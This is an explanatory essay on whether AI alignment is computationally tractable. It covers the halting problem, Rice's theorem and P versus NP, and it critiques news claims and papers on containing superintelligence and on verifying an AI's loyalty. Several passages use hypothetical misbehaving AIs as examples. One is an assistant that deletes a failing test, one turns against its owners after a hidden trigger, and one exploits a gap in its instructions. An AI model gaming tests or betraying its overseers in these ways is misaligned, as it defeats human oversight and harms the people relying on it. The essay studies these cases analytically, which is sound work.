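# Whether AI alignment is tractable, and the arguments that it is computationally impossible

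## The question and the computer science behind it

AI alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers or users intend, without serious harm to others. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is a small failure of alignment. The failures that worry researchers most involve a system that is more capable than its developers and pursues an aim they never wanted and can no longer correct. Most people who work on alignment assume that it is difficult but possible. Some writers argue that it is impossible because it contains problems that no computer can solve, or that no computer can solve in time. The theorems they cite are mostly sound, but there is dispute over whether they apply to alignment.

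Part of the confusion is that "tractable" has two meanings. In computer science, a problem is tractable if some method solves it with resources (usually time) that grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of n symbols. In ordinary use, a problem is tractable if people can solve it with realistic effort. Neither sense implies the other. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps meets the technical definition, but on an input of ten symbols it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps and would never finish. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps doesn't meet the definition, but it is usable if n never goes above 30, where it needs about a billion steps. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about the central open question of his field in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He notes that a method could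 be efficient on paper but too slow ever to use, and that software could work well on the problems people care about even if no efficient method exists.

### Five tasks under one name

"Solving alignment" can also mean several different jobs. Suppose that a delivery company wants an AI to schedule its vans without endangering anyone.

- Checking any AI whatever: a regulator wants one program that takes the code of any AI at all and reports, always correctly, whether that AI would ever endanger someone.
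- Checking one given AI: the company has bought a particular scheduler and wants to know whether this one is safe.
- Building one AI that is aligned: engineers are free to choose the design, and they need only one that works.
- Computing the best action: each morning the scheduler must find the plan that scores highest on some stated measure.
- Learning what people value: someone has to find out what the measure should be, for instance how much delay customers would accept in return for slower driving past schools. The cost here includes questions put to people as well as computing time.

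A proof that one of these is impossible may not apply to the others. The regulator's universal checker has to work on every program anyone could write, including programs written to confuse it. The engineers need only one suitable program, so they can throw away any design they do not understand and keep the twenty-line scheduler whose every branch they can follow. A scheduler is not misaligned just because it settles for a good route when it cannot find the best one, unless the company intended the best route or nothing.

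The tasks are still connected. Engineers could build an aligned AI by luck and never know it. To be confident that it is aligned, they need to do some checking, though only of the AI they built. Checking requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, which again raises the question of what people value.

### Algorithms and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. Alan Turing defined this idea precisely in 1936 with what is now called the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine finds the rule that matches its current state and the symbol under the head. That rule either stops the machine or specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which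 state comes next. A Turing machine can carry out any algorithm that runs on a modern computer, including a neural network, which is a very long series of arithmetic operations. Any limit on what Turing machines can compute is therefore also a limit on what computers can compute.

A program is itself a string of symbols. So one program can take the text of another program as its input, or even its own text, and Turing's most famous proof depends on this. The halting problem asks, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops on that input or runs for ever. No algorithm gives the right answer every time, and the proof is short:

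1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that solves the problem. Given any program p and input x, H always finishes, and it outputs "halts" if p stops on x and "loops" if p runs for ever.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out what p does when its input is p's own text. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops at once.
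3. Now run D on the text of D. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops, and H was wrong. If H outputs "loops", D stops, and H was wrong again.
4. H therefore fails on at least one input. Since step 1 assumed nothing about how H works, no program can do what H was supposed to do.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The halting problem, deciding whether a given program stops on a given input, is undecidable because for any algorithm proposed to solve it, one can construct a program on which that algorithm fails. No single program makes every algorithm fail, because any particular program on a particular input either stops or doesn't, and one of two trivial algorithms (one always prints "halts", the other always prints "loops") is right about it, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability therefore applies only to infinite collections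 of cases.

Turing's proof also depends on requiring a correct answer every time. A checker could approve a program only if every loop in it has a preset number of repetitions and no routine calls itself. This checker would be sound, meaning that it never approves a program that runs forever, but it would not be complete, because it would reject many programs that do stop. Turing's proof rules out a checker that always finishes and is both sound and complete over all programs. It does not rule out checkers that are sound but incomplete, or questions with a time limit, since running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

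### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that undecidability extends beyond the halting problem. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

"Prints 7 on every input" is such a property, and it shows how the proof works. If a checker could decide this property for all programs, we could use it to find out whether any program p halts on an input x. We would write a new program Q that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then prints 7. Q prints 7 on every input if p halts on x, and otherwise prints nothing. The checker's answer about Q would therefore show whether p halts on x, without our having to run Q. But no algorithm can decide this for every p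 and x, so the checker cannot exist. Small changes to Q give the same result for other properties of what programs compute.

Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, so it doesn't apply to the length of the code. Two programs can compute the same outputs from the same inputs while one is ten times as long as the other, and counting characters is enough to decide whether a program has fewer than a thousand. The theorem does apply to whether a program ever outputs a command that opens the van doors at speed, which makes that question undecidable over all programs. In a suitable programming language, however, a simple search can decide whether the code contains an instruction that operates the doors. If there is no other way to operate them, a program without such an instruction will never output the dangerous command. Engineers who control how a program is written can often replace an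 undecidable question with a decidable one in this way, but they will reject some programs that would have been fine.

### Problems that take too long

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case of it. Complexity theory studies how long it takes to solve the problems that algorithms can solve. Its standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. An algorithm can solve it by trying every tour, but 20 cities allow about 60 million billion tours, and each added city multiplies that number.

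Theorists turn such problems into yes-or-no questions to sort them by difficulty. Here the question is whether some tour is no longer than a given distance.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For example, the question of whether a given tour visits every city once and stays within a distance limit is in P, because an algorithm can answer it by checking off the cities and adding up the distances.

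NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have a short certificate, a piece of evidence that lets someone check the answer in polynomial time. "Is there any tour within the budget?" is in NP because a tour within the budget serves as the certificate. Such a tour may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. Everything in P is also in NP, because a question that can be answered in polynomial time can be checked without a certificate.

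The class coNP contains the questions whose *no* answers have short certificates, such as "Does every tour exceed the budget?" A single tour within the budget proves that the answer is no, but no one knows of a kind of short certificate that would prove every yes answer. The same is true of "Is this the shortest possible tour?"

Checking the length of a tour can be far easier than proving that no shorter tour exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could check that length. By June researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69. They didn't close the gap until May 2004, when they proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on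 one processor.

PSPACE is a larger class. It consists of the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP, because a program can try the tours one after another and reuse the same memory for each. It also contains questions about games. Suppose two players take turns choosing the next city, one trying to keep the trip within the budget and the other trying to push it over. The first player can always succeed if there is a first choice such that, for every reply, there is a further choice, and so on, that keeps the whole trip within the budget. A program can explore this game with little memory, because it stores only the line of play it is following. But a single tour no longer serves as a certificate, because a winning strategy must cover every reply.

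A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. The budget question is NP-hard and also lies in NP itself, which makes it NP-complete. Fortnow puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all the others.

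Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he believes the classes differ and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Of the two families of impossibility argument, one rests on Turing's and Rice's theorems, which hold unconditionally. The other rests on NP-hardness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ, as most specialists believe.

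Two announcements in the autumn of 2026 were relevant to whether P equals NP but did not settle it. In October OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions on three variables each. The widely used exponential-time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps on n variables in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In the new algorithm the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n·log log n/√(log n). Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. The algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P and NP could differ even if the hypothesis is false.

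In November Anthropic released a proof, checked with the Lean proof verifier, that VP and VNP differ. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP that concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but added that it does not carry over to P and NP, because circuits restricted to arithmetic may be much weaker than ordinary computation. Eurasia Review explains that, for tours, the algebraic problem is to compute one enormous expression that encodes every tour. A program looking for one tour within a set limit does not have to compute that expression.

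### Worst case and typical case

All these classes describe the worst case, the hardest input of each size. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method fails on some lists of cities. The lists a delivery company works with may not be among them. Mathematicians solved the Swedish tour exactly, even though it has far too many possible routes to try each one.

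The new 3-SAT algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than anyone thought possible, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it "will never beat" conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind many of today's practical solvers. Such a solver tries out values and, whenever it reaches a contradiction, records a condition that rules out the same mistake later. This can take exponential time on the worst inputs, but it finishes quickly on many inputs from industry.

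Worst cases still matter. Cryptographers deliberately generate inputs that are hard to solve, and their codes would be useless if methods for typical cases could break them. Similarly, an AI trained to pass a particular checker might end up with behaviour that the checker handles badly. Anyone who relies on typical cases needs some reason to think that nothing is selecting for difficult inputs.

### The direction of a reduction

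Theorists usually prove a problem hard by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be hard into the new one. If every case of problem A can be translated into a case of problem B whose solution also solves the original case, then B is at least as hard as A. The program Q was a reduction that showed that deciding whether a program prints 7 is at least as hard as deciding whether one halts.

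The direction is easy to get backwards, and the mistake is serious. For example, one could sort the numbers 5, 2, 9 and 4 using a solver for the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Each number x becomes a city at the point (x, x²). The cities lie along a curve that always bends the same way, so the shortest round trip follows the curve and then returns directly to its start. A traveller who starts at the leftmost city and goes first to whichever of its two neighbours on the trip has the smaller number visits the cities in the order 2, 4, 5, 9.

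Translating sorting into the travelling salesman problem doesn't make sorting hard. An ordinary routine sorts a million numbers with about twenty million comparisons. The translation shows only that the travelling salesman problem is at least as hard as sorting. Showing that sorting is hard would require a fast translation in the other direction, from every travelling salesman problem to a sorting problem, and no such translation exists unless P equals NP.

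A reduction that does prove hardness starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard. One such problem is deciding whether a round trip can visit each of n towns exactly once, using only the roads that join some pairs of them. We can turn this into a tour problem by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if none does, then asking whether there is a tour of length at most n. A tour of n towns has n legs, so its length is at most n only if every leg is a road. Every case of the original problem can be converted this way, so the tour problem is NP-hard too.

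The translation must also avoid making the problem much larger. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, even though a tour problem can be restated as a 3-SAT problem. A natural translation needs a variable for every pairing of a city with a position in the tour, which makes n² variables for n cities, and this growth cancels the gain in speed. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, as Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity.

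The same test applies to the popular claim that alignment combines the travelling salesman and halting problems. Saying that an aligned AI might plan routes, or that a developer might want a halting checker, translates alignment into the hard problem, as in the sorting example. The claim needs a translation from the hard problem into a specific alignment task. The halting problem translates into the task of checking any given AI, by replacing "print 7" in program Q with a harmful act. The travelling salesman problem translates into the task of computing the best action, since a customer can ask for the shortest route. But a hard problem cannot be translated this way into building one aligned AI, because a single task does not contain an infinite family of cases. Requiring a method that turns every possible specification into a program that meets it would create such a family, and that problem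 is undecidable if the specifications are rich enough. A developer with one specification to meet and a free choice of design does not need the general method.

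## The claim that alignment combines the travelling salesman and halting problems

In early October 2026 the news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that nobody can make an AI completely predictable and safe, because at least two mathematical limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. The first is time. The fastest computer would need 8.4 quadrillion years to find the shortest delivery route through 30 cities by trying every order. The second is Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can check any code whatever and guarantee that it always behaves as its author meant. Alignment supposedly faces both limits, because developers have too many combinations of safety settings to test and no algorithm can give them a proof instead. A Russian-language article on another Ukrainian news site, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility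 of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"), made the same argument with the same figures.

The mention of unlimited computing power is a mistake. A computer with unlimited time could try every route in the travelling salesman problem, so only the obstacle from Rice's theorem would remain.

### Where the claim comes from

Both articles credit a study in the Transactions of the American Mathematical Society, but neither gives its author, title or year. It is probably the paper in which Rice published his theorem, 73 years before the articles, because that paper appeared in the same journal and both articles date the theorem to 1953. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) concerns sets of non-negative integers and proves that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", which in modern terms means that no algorithm can decide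 membership of such a class. If this is the study they mean, its publication in a respected journal supports the theorem but not the rest of the argument. The paper could not have covered the quantum search algorithm that both articles discuss, because Lov Grover published it in 1996.

Both halves of the argument appeared before the October articles. A month earlier, RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), which drew on the French science site Futura, discussed the halting problem and Rice's theorem but not the travelling salesman problem. A 2025 essay in Scientific American argued from the number of combinations instead. Its author called alignment "a fool's errand" because of the scale of the task, and gave the example of chess, which has an astronomical number of possibilities on a board of only 64 squares.

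*The Alignment Trap* (2025) offers five supposedly independent proofs that alignment is impossible. In one of them, it claims that the set of safe policies has measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But engineers don't pick policies at random, and members of a set with measure zero can be easy to find. The whole numbers, for example, have measure zero among the real numbers, yet anyone can write one down.

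Computational hardness can also support the opposite conclusion. *The Complexity Cliff*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that alignment becomes tractable if tasks such as perfect deception are NP-hard, because a misaligned AI couldn't do them either. The post is weak evidence, since it relies on an unfinished proof about P and NP and its link to that proof is a placeholder. But it does point to a gap in the October argument, which applies the limits of computation to the people checking an AI but not to the AI itself.

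### The missing reduction

The argument is easier to assess as a series of steps:

1. Finding the shortest route means trying every order of the cities, and the number of orders soon exceeds what any computer can try.
2. No program can decide, for any code whatever, whether that code always behaves as its author intended.
3. To align an AI, developers must guarantee that it acts safely in every situation.
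4. They could get this guarantee only by testing every combination of settings, which takes too long, or by using the universal checker that Rice's theorem rules out.
5. Therefore nobody can align an AI.

The argument includes no reduction from either hard problem to the alignment of a particular system. For the travelling salesman, the articles note only that both tasks involve a huge number of combinations. But 30 names can be ordered in as many ways as 30 cities, and a computer can alphabetize them with fewer than 150 comparisons.

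The halting problem does reduce to the task of checking *any given* AI, but writers can easily drop the qualification "any given". OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* (2026) starts with the impossibility of a "universal safety checker" and two paragraphs later treats the same argument as a proof that alignment is impossible. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can judge every AI, but argue that developers can still build provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. Their work counts against RBC-Ukraine's statement that scientists have abandoned mathematical proofs of safety and use only limited tests.

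### The route arithmetic

The October figures are correct for a search that tries every order. Twenty cities can be visited in 20! (20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1) orders, or about 2.4 quintillion. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. For 30 cities, trying all 30! orders would take 8.4 quadrillion years, about 600,000 times the age of the universe.

But this method counts each round trip through 20 cities 40 times, because the same loop can start at any of the 20 cities and run in either direction. Dropping the duplicates leaves 19!/2 routes and cuts the time to about two years. A billion routes a second is also much slower than "the fastest computer". The largest supercomputers perform more than a billion billion additions a second, so at full efficiency one of them could add up all the distinct 20-city routes in about a second, though it would still need millions of years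 for 30 cities.

A better algorithm, such as the one Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, helps far more than a faster machine. Suppose that a van has left the depot, visited cities A, B and C in some order, and is now at C. The best way to finish the trip depends on where the van is and which cities remain, but not on whether it visited A or B first. The algorithm therefore compares depot–A–B–C with depot–B–A–C, stores the shorter length and discards the other. It does this for every set of visited cities and every possible last city, starting with the smallest sets and using their stored results to compute those for larger sets. For a set of ten cities with a given last city, later steps use one stored length instead of considering all 362,880 possible orders.

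The whole computation takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. These are the times at a billion steps a second:

| Method | 20 cities | 30 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Try every order | 77 years | 8.4 quadrillion years |
| Try every distinct route | about 2 years | about 140 trillion years |
| Grover's quantum search over every order | about 2 seconds | about 6 months |
| Held–Karp on an ordinary computer | 0.4 seconds | 16 minutes |

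Held–Karp always finds the shortest route, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of cities. Solving for 40 cities would take about 20 days and for 50 cities about 89 years, and the stored table would outgrow most computers' memory before the number of cities got that high. The October articles are right that the problem becomes impractical to solve as cities are added, but they give the wrong reason.

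Accounts of computational hardness often make this mistake. *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an AFP interview in The Standard, explained the exponential-time hypothesis as the idea that computers can solve some problems "only by trying nearly every possible answer". The Held–Karp algorithm solves the travelling salesman problem for 30 cities in about a trillion steps, although the number of distinct routes is more than a million trillion times larger. This is consistent with the hypothesis.

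### What a quantum computer would change

RBC-Ukraine uses the Grover times in the table to argue that even quantum computers only postpone the problem. This is true of Grover's algorithm, which finds a wanted item among N unsorted candidates in about √N steps.

A quantum computer can hold all N candidates in a superposition, but a measurement returns only one of them. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of getting that candidate. The amplitudes all start at 1/√N, so measuring immediately would be a random guess. Each step of the algorithm raises the amplitude of the wanted candidate by at most about 2/√N, and after roughly 0.8 × √N steps a measurement almost certainly returns it. To find a shortest route, the program searches for any route shorter than a limit, then repeats the search with a lower limit.

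Complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reminds readers at the top of his blog, above *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and his other posts, that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel. The October figures also assume a quantum computer performing a billion Grover steps a second, each of which includes adding up a whole route. No such machine exists, and for 30 cities it would take months longer than an ordinary computer running Held–Karp.

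Quantum computers do much better on some problems with a special structure. One is factoring, which means splitting a number such as 688,826,081 into 25,253 × 27,277 (Jie Wang, Fortune, 2023). Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time by finding a repeating pattern in their arithmetic, but nobody knows of a similar pattern in the travelling salesman problem. Quantum computers don't get around Rice's theorem either. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly, so a question that is undecidable for an ordinary computer is also undecidable for a quantum one.

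### How to rule out every other route

Researchers have long found exact solutions for far more than 30 cities. Cook's *In pursuit of the traveling salesman* describes a team that in 1954 found a tour of 49 American cities and proved that none was shorter. Newsweek reported at the time that 50 cities allow about 10⁶² possible itineraries. Trying them at a billion a second would take more than 10⁴⁵ years.

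George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson wrote down conditions that every tour must satisfy and calculated the smallest total length those conditions allow, without going through the itineraries. This length is a lower bound, meaning that no tour can be shorter.

Suppose there are six towns, three on each side of a strait. Towns on the same side are 1 km apart, and every crossing is 100 km. Every tour uses two links at each town. The shortest set of links that meets this condition is a triangle on each side, 6 km in all, so no tour can be shorter than 6 km. Two separate triangles are not a tour, however, because every tour must cross the strait at least twice. Adding that condition raises the minimum to 204 km, with 200 km for the two crossings and 4 km for the other four links. A tour of that length exists, so it must be the shortest, and we know this without checking the 60 possible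 tours one by one.

Solving the 24,978-place Swedish tour took two methods. Keld Helsgaun's program found the route by repeatedly removing a few links from a complete tour, reconnecting the pieces differently and keeping the result if it was shorter. This method finds excellent routes but can't prove that they are the shortest, because a better route might differ from the current one in too many places for the program to find. Researchers proved that the route was the shortest using lower bounds of the kind used in 1954. When new conditions stopped helping, their program split the tours into those that use a particular link and those that don't, and bounded each group separately, until no group could contain a shorter tour.

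People still cite brute-force figures. According to the University of Waterloo's *UK49687*, the Washington Post reported in February 2018 that a computer would need at least 1,000 years to find the best route through 22 points. Mathematicians had already computed the shortest tour of 24,727 British pubs in ten months on a fast computer, and they later extended it to nearly every pub in the country.

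None of this gives a fast method for every possible map. Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman* distinguishes finding such a method from solving a particular list of 100,000 cities. Developers who want to check the one AI they have built face the second kind of problem, though that AI may still be too hard to check.

### Counting cases in a safety test

The only safety calculation in the October articles involves six safety parameters with ten settings each, which give a million combinations. At the rate the articles use for routes, a computer would check them all in a millisecond. A realistic test would be slower, but even if each combination required running the AI for a second, one machine would finish in under twelve days.

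RBC-Ukraine's argument is stronger when it adds that real systems have many more parameters. Testing every combination of twenty parameters with ten settings each would take about 3,000 years at a billion cases a second, and a chatbot accepts far more possible inputs than that, so nobody will ever test one on every input. This is a sound objection to exhaustive testing, and it doesn't depend on the travelling salesman problem.

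However, a proof can cover a very large number of cases without checking each one. A processor's circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers accepts 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, about a million times more than the 30! orders of 30 cities. In the simplest design, the circuit is a chain of 64 identical stages, each adding one binary digit from each number and a carry from the stage before. A stage has only eight possible inputs. If it handles all eight correctly, it always passes the right carry to the next stage, so the chain is correct for every pair of numbers.

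The short proof is possible because engineers gave the circuit a simple, regular structure, which trained neural networks usually lack. Some proofs show that checking networks is hard in the worst case, but they use their own reductions and don't depend on the number of settings.

### Whether an AI can be 2% misaligned

RBC-Ukraine also compares AI developers with logistics companies, which use simplified rules to find, within seconds, routes that are a few per cent longer than the ideal. Developers likewise build AI systems that work well without offering absolute guarantees.

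As the comparison implies, perfection is usually unnecessary. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, asks only for a significant chance that anyone survives. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that none of his argument is about anything "being impossible in principle". He thinks people will fail at a task that could be done. An argument that *perfect* alignment is impossible therefore doesn't address his main worry, and gives no reason to think that the more modest goal is out of reach.

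But "2% misaligned" doesn't have a clear meaning in the way that "2% too long" does. A 1,000 km route that is 2% too long wastes 20 km of driving. If an AI scheduler makes every plan 2% less efficient, the company may never notice. If 2% of its 10,000 daily actions are harmful, it does 200 harmful things a day, and the damage depends on what they are. Or suppose the company listed 50 things for the scheduler to consider but forgot the speed of its vans near schools. The list is 98% complete, but if speeding past schools saves a minute, the scheduler has a reason to plan for it on every trip, so a 2% gap in the instructions can affect all of the system's behaviour.

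AI failures can also be linked, since many copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a bad route delays one van. OpEdNews acknowledges that people already rely on banking and car software without explicit guarantees, but replies that a rogue AI could do systemic damage, for example by hacking the military systems of two great powers at once. This is a good reason to demand more evidence of safety from AI than from a route planner, but it doesn't affect whether that evidence can be computed.

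Dispatchers can also know how much longer, at most, their route is than the best one. If the lower bound is 980 km and their route is 1,000 km, they can save at most 20 km, even if they haven't considered every route. The Eurasia Review article recommends that buyers of planning software insist on seeing such a bound. AI developers have no comparable figure for the harm their system might do in untested situations. They can estimate a failure rate, but how low it must be depends on the harm a failure would cause.

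An approximate answer is also not always easier to find than an exact one. Haulage companies benefit because, on a map, going from A to B by way of C is never shorter than going directly. Without that rule, even finding a route within 2% of the shortest can be intractable. For example, the NP-hard question of whether a round trip can visit every town using only roads can be turned into a tour problem as before, but with the distance between towns without a road set to 1,000 instead of 2. For 100 towns, a roads-only trip has length 100 and any other has length at least 1,099, so a method that always came within 2% of the best would answer the question. Whether an approximate answer is easy to find depends on the structure of the problem, and the October articles give no reason to think that alignment is structured like distances on a map.

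## Proofs that no program can check every AI

Computer scientists had already published a reduction from the halting problem to alignment before the October news stories, which offered none. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a machine far more intelligent than any human, which runs a program R on an input D (the state of the world) and acts on the result. The paper calls the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Switching the machine off for good would not count, because that would block harmless actions too. Containment in this sense therefore requires a harm-checker that is sound and complete.

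### From a harm-checker to the halting problem

The proof assumes that such a checker exists and then uses it to do something impossible:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program called Harm. Given any program R and input D, it always finishes. It outputs "yes" if running R on D would harm people and "no" if it would not.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, which takes the description of a Turing machine T and an input I. It first simulates T on I, which harms nobody because the simulation has no contact with the outside world. If the simulation ends, HaltHarm carries out some definite harmful act.
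3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops on I. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful act.
4. Give Harm the text of HaltHarm, together with T and I. It outputs "yes" exactly when T stops on I, so it has solved the halting problem for this case without anyone running HaltHarm.
5. The same steps work for every T and I. Since no program solves the halting problem for all of them, Harm cannot exist.

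The proof is correct. It is the earlier argument about program Q, with a harmful act in place of printing 7, and it would work for any other act, such as playing a tune. It does not depend on the program being intelligent, since HaltHarm is only a few lines long. Fred Cohen used similar reasoning in the 1980s to show that no program can detect every computer virus without ever raising a false alarm. Antivirus software has been useful anyway, though it misses some viruses and blocks some harmless files.

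Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. They then treat the machine as if it were every Turing machine at once, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

A single AI can present infinitely many cases to check if it accepts infinitely many inputs. For example, an assistant might run any program a user types in, including programs that end with a harmful act. The assistant's own code never changes, but no checker can tell, for every possible input, whether it will do harm. However, a company deciding whether to release this assistant doesn't need such a checker. It can quickly work out that the assistant is unsafe, because a user could type in a program that just performs the harmful act.

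Being able to simulate any program also does not by itself make a system's harm undecidable. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, and that code can be written to perform any computation. Apart from occasional bugs, the browser still keeps the code away from the user's files because it never passes on an instruction to open them. HaltHarm is hard to judge only because it does something harmful if an arbitrary computation ends.

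Popular accounts dropped these conditions. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* reported that no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world". The proof supports this only for an algorithm that must work on every possible AI, not for one that checks a particular AI before somebody switches it on. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post, goes further and concludes from the undecidability of aligned behaviour that it is "mathematically provably impossible" to ensure that an AI never breaks its rules. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence, is more careful. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he accepts the proof that containment is unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs".

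### Whether an AI will stay loyal for ever

In the funding proposal *Proving Computational Hardness of Verifying Alignment Desirata*, Alexander Bistagne starts from the worry that if nobody can tell that a program will loop forever, nobody can verify that an AI will never betray its users. He posted his argument on LessWrong in 2023.

An AI could do its job perfectly while also simulating one more step of a Turing machine T each day. If the simulation ends, the AI turns against its owners the next morning. It stays loyal forever if and only if T never halts, so a perfect test of loyalty would solve the halting problem. Bistagne assumes that the AI's code is fixed, that it can carry out any computation and that a Turing machine could simulate its surroundings. These assumptions mostly make the tester's job easier, which strengthens the result.

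In this version, simulating an AI for long enough will reveal any betrayal of its owners, but no length of simulation can confirm that it is loyal, because the betrayal might come a day later. Bistagne showed that testing loyalty is co-RE-hard, meaning at least as hard as confirming that a program runs for ever. So even a tester with unlimited time could not approve every loyal AI without also approving some disloyal ones.

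The Alignment Forum, an alignment research site, rejected the paper. Bistagne later closed the project and wrote that his results were "not especially clear". That is a reason to be wary of his definitions, but the reduction is short enough for a reader to check.

He had presented the result as showing that the alignment problem is uncomputable. A reader objected that programmers can write programs and prove that they stop, even though no single method can determine this for all programs. He agreed that he had shown only that testing for alignment is uncomputable in the worst case. On reflection, the reader thought that many developers do more or less try to build aligned AI by generating arbitrary programs and testing each one.

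Training a neural network resembles this. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network scores well, and then developers test the result. But the search stays within one architecture, and a single pass through the network takes a preset number of arithmetic operations, so the pass always finishes. The halting problem becomes relevant when developers run the network in an open-ended loop and give it memory it can write to, as they do with AI agents. Checking a single pass can also take too long, but the proofs of that don't depend on the halting problem.

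He thought such proofs might at least persuade regulators to ignore companies that claim they can detect whether an opaque AI is aligned. This is a reasonable use of the theorem if the company claims its test works on every AI. If the claim is narrower, the regulator has to ask which systems the test covers and what happens to the rest.

### A checker that may answer "don't know"

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers only have to judge particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and can write those programs to be easy to judge. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

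Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, shows that some particular cases can be settled even when no general method exists. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any machine with the same number of states can write before stopping. No algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it is a busy beaver. For five states, the best candidate in 2021 was a machine from 1989 that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines were still in doubt because they seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-verified proof.

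The example also shows why particular cases can be hard. The best six-state machine known to Alfonseca and colleagues ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. They explain that the question has a solution for any given number of states, but is undecidable in the sense that the algorithm needed to solve it must become more complex without limit as the number grows. They think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. This may be true, but the theorem doesn't show how hard any particular AI would be to judge, which its designers can partly control.

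A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes declining to give a verdict. Suppose the programming language for delivery vans has two instructions that affect the doors. The first opens them only if the van is stationary, a condition the van's hardware enforces. The second opens them at any speed. Programs cannot rewrite themselves while running. The checker reads the program's text once, looking for the second instruction. It outputs "safe" if the instruction is absent and "don't know" otherwise.

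| Program | Does it ever open the doors while the van is moving? | Checker's output |
|---|---|---|
| Never operates the doors | No | Safe |
| Uses only the conditional instruction | No | Safe |
| Simulates T, then uses the unconditional instruction; T stops | Yes, if the van is moving at that moment | Don't know |
| The same program; T never stops | No | Don't know |

The last two rows show the van's version of HaltHarm. The proof depends on the checker's output revealing whether T stops, but here the output is "don't know" in both cases. The checker always finishes and never approves a dangerous program, but it also does not approve a harmless one when T runs forever. It is sound but not complete, and the theorem rules out only checkers that are both.

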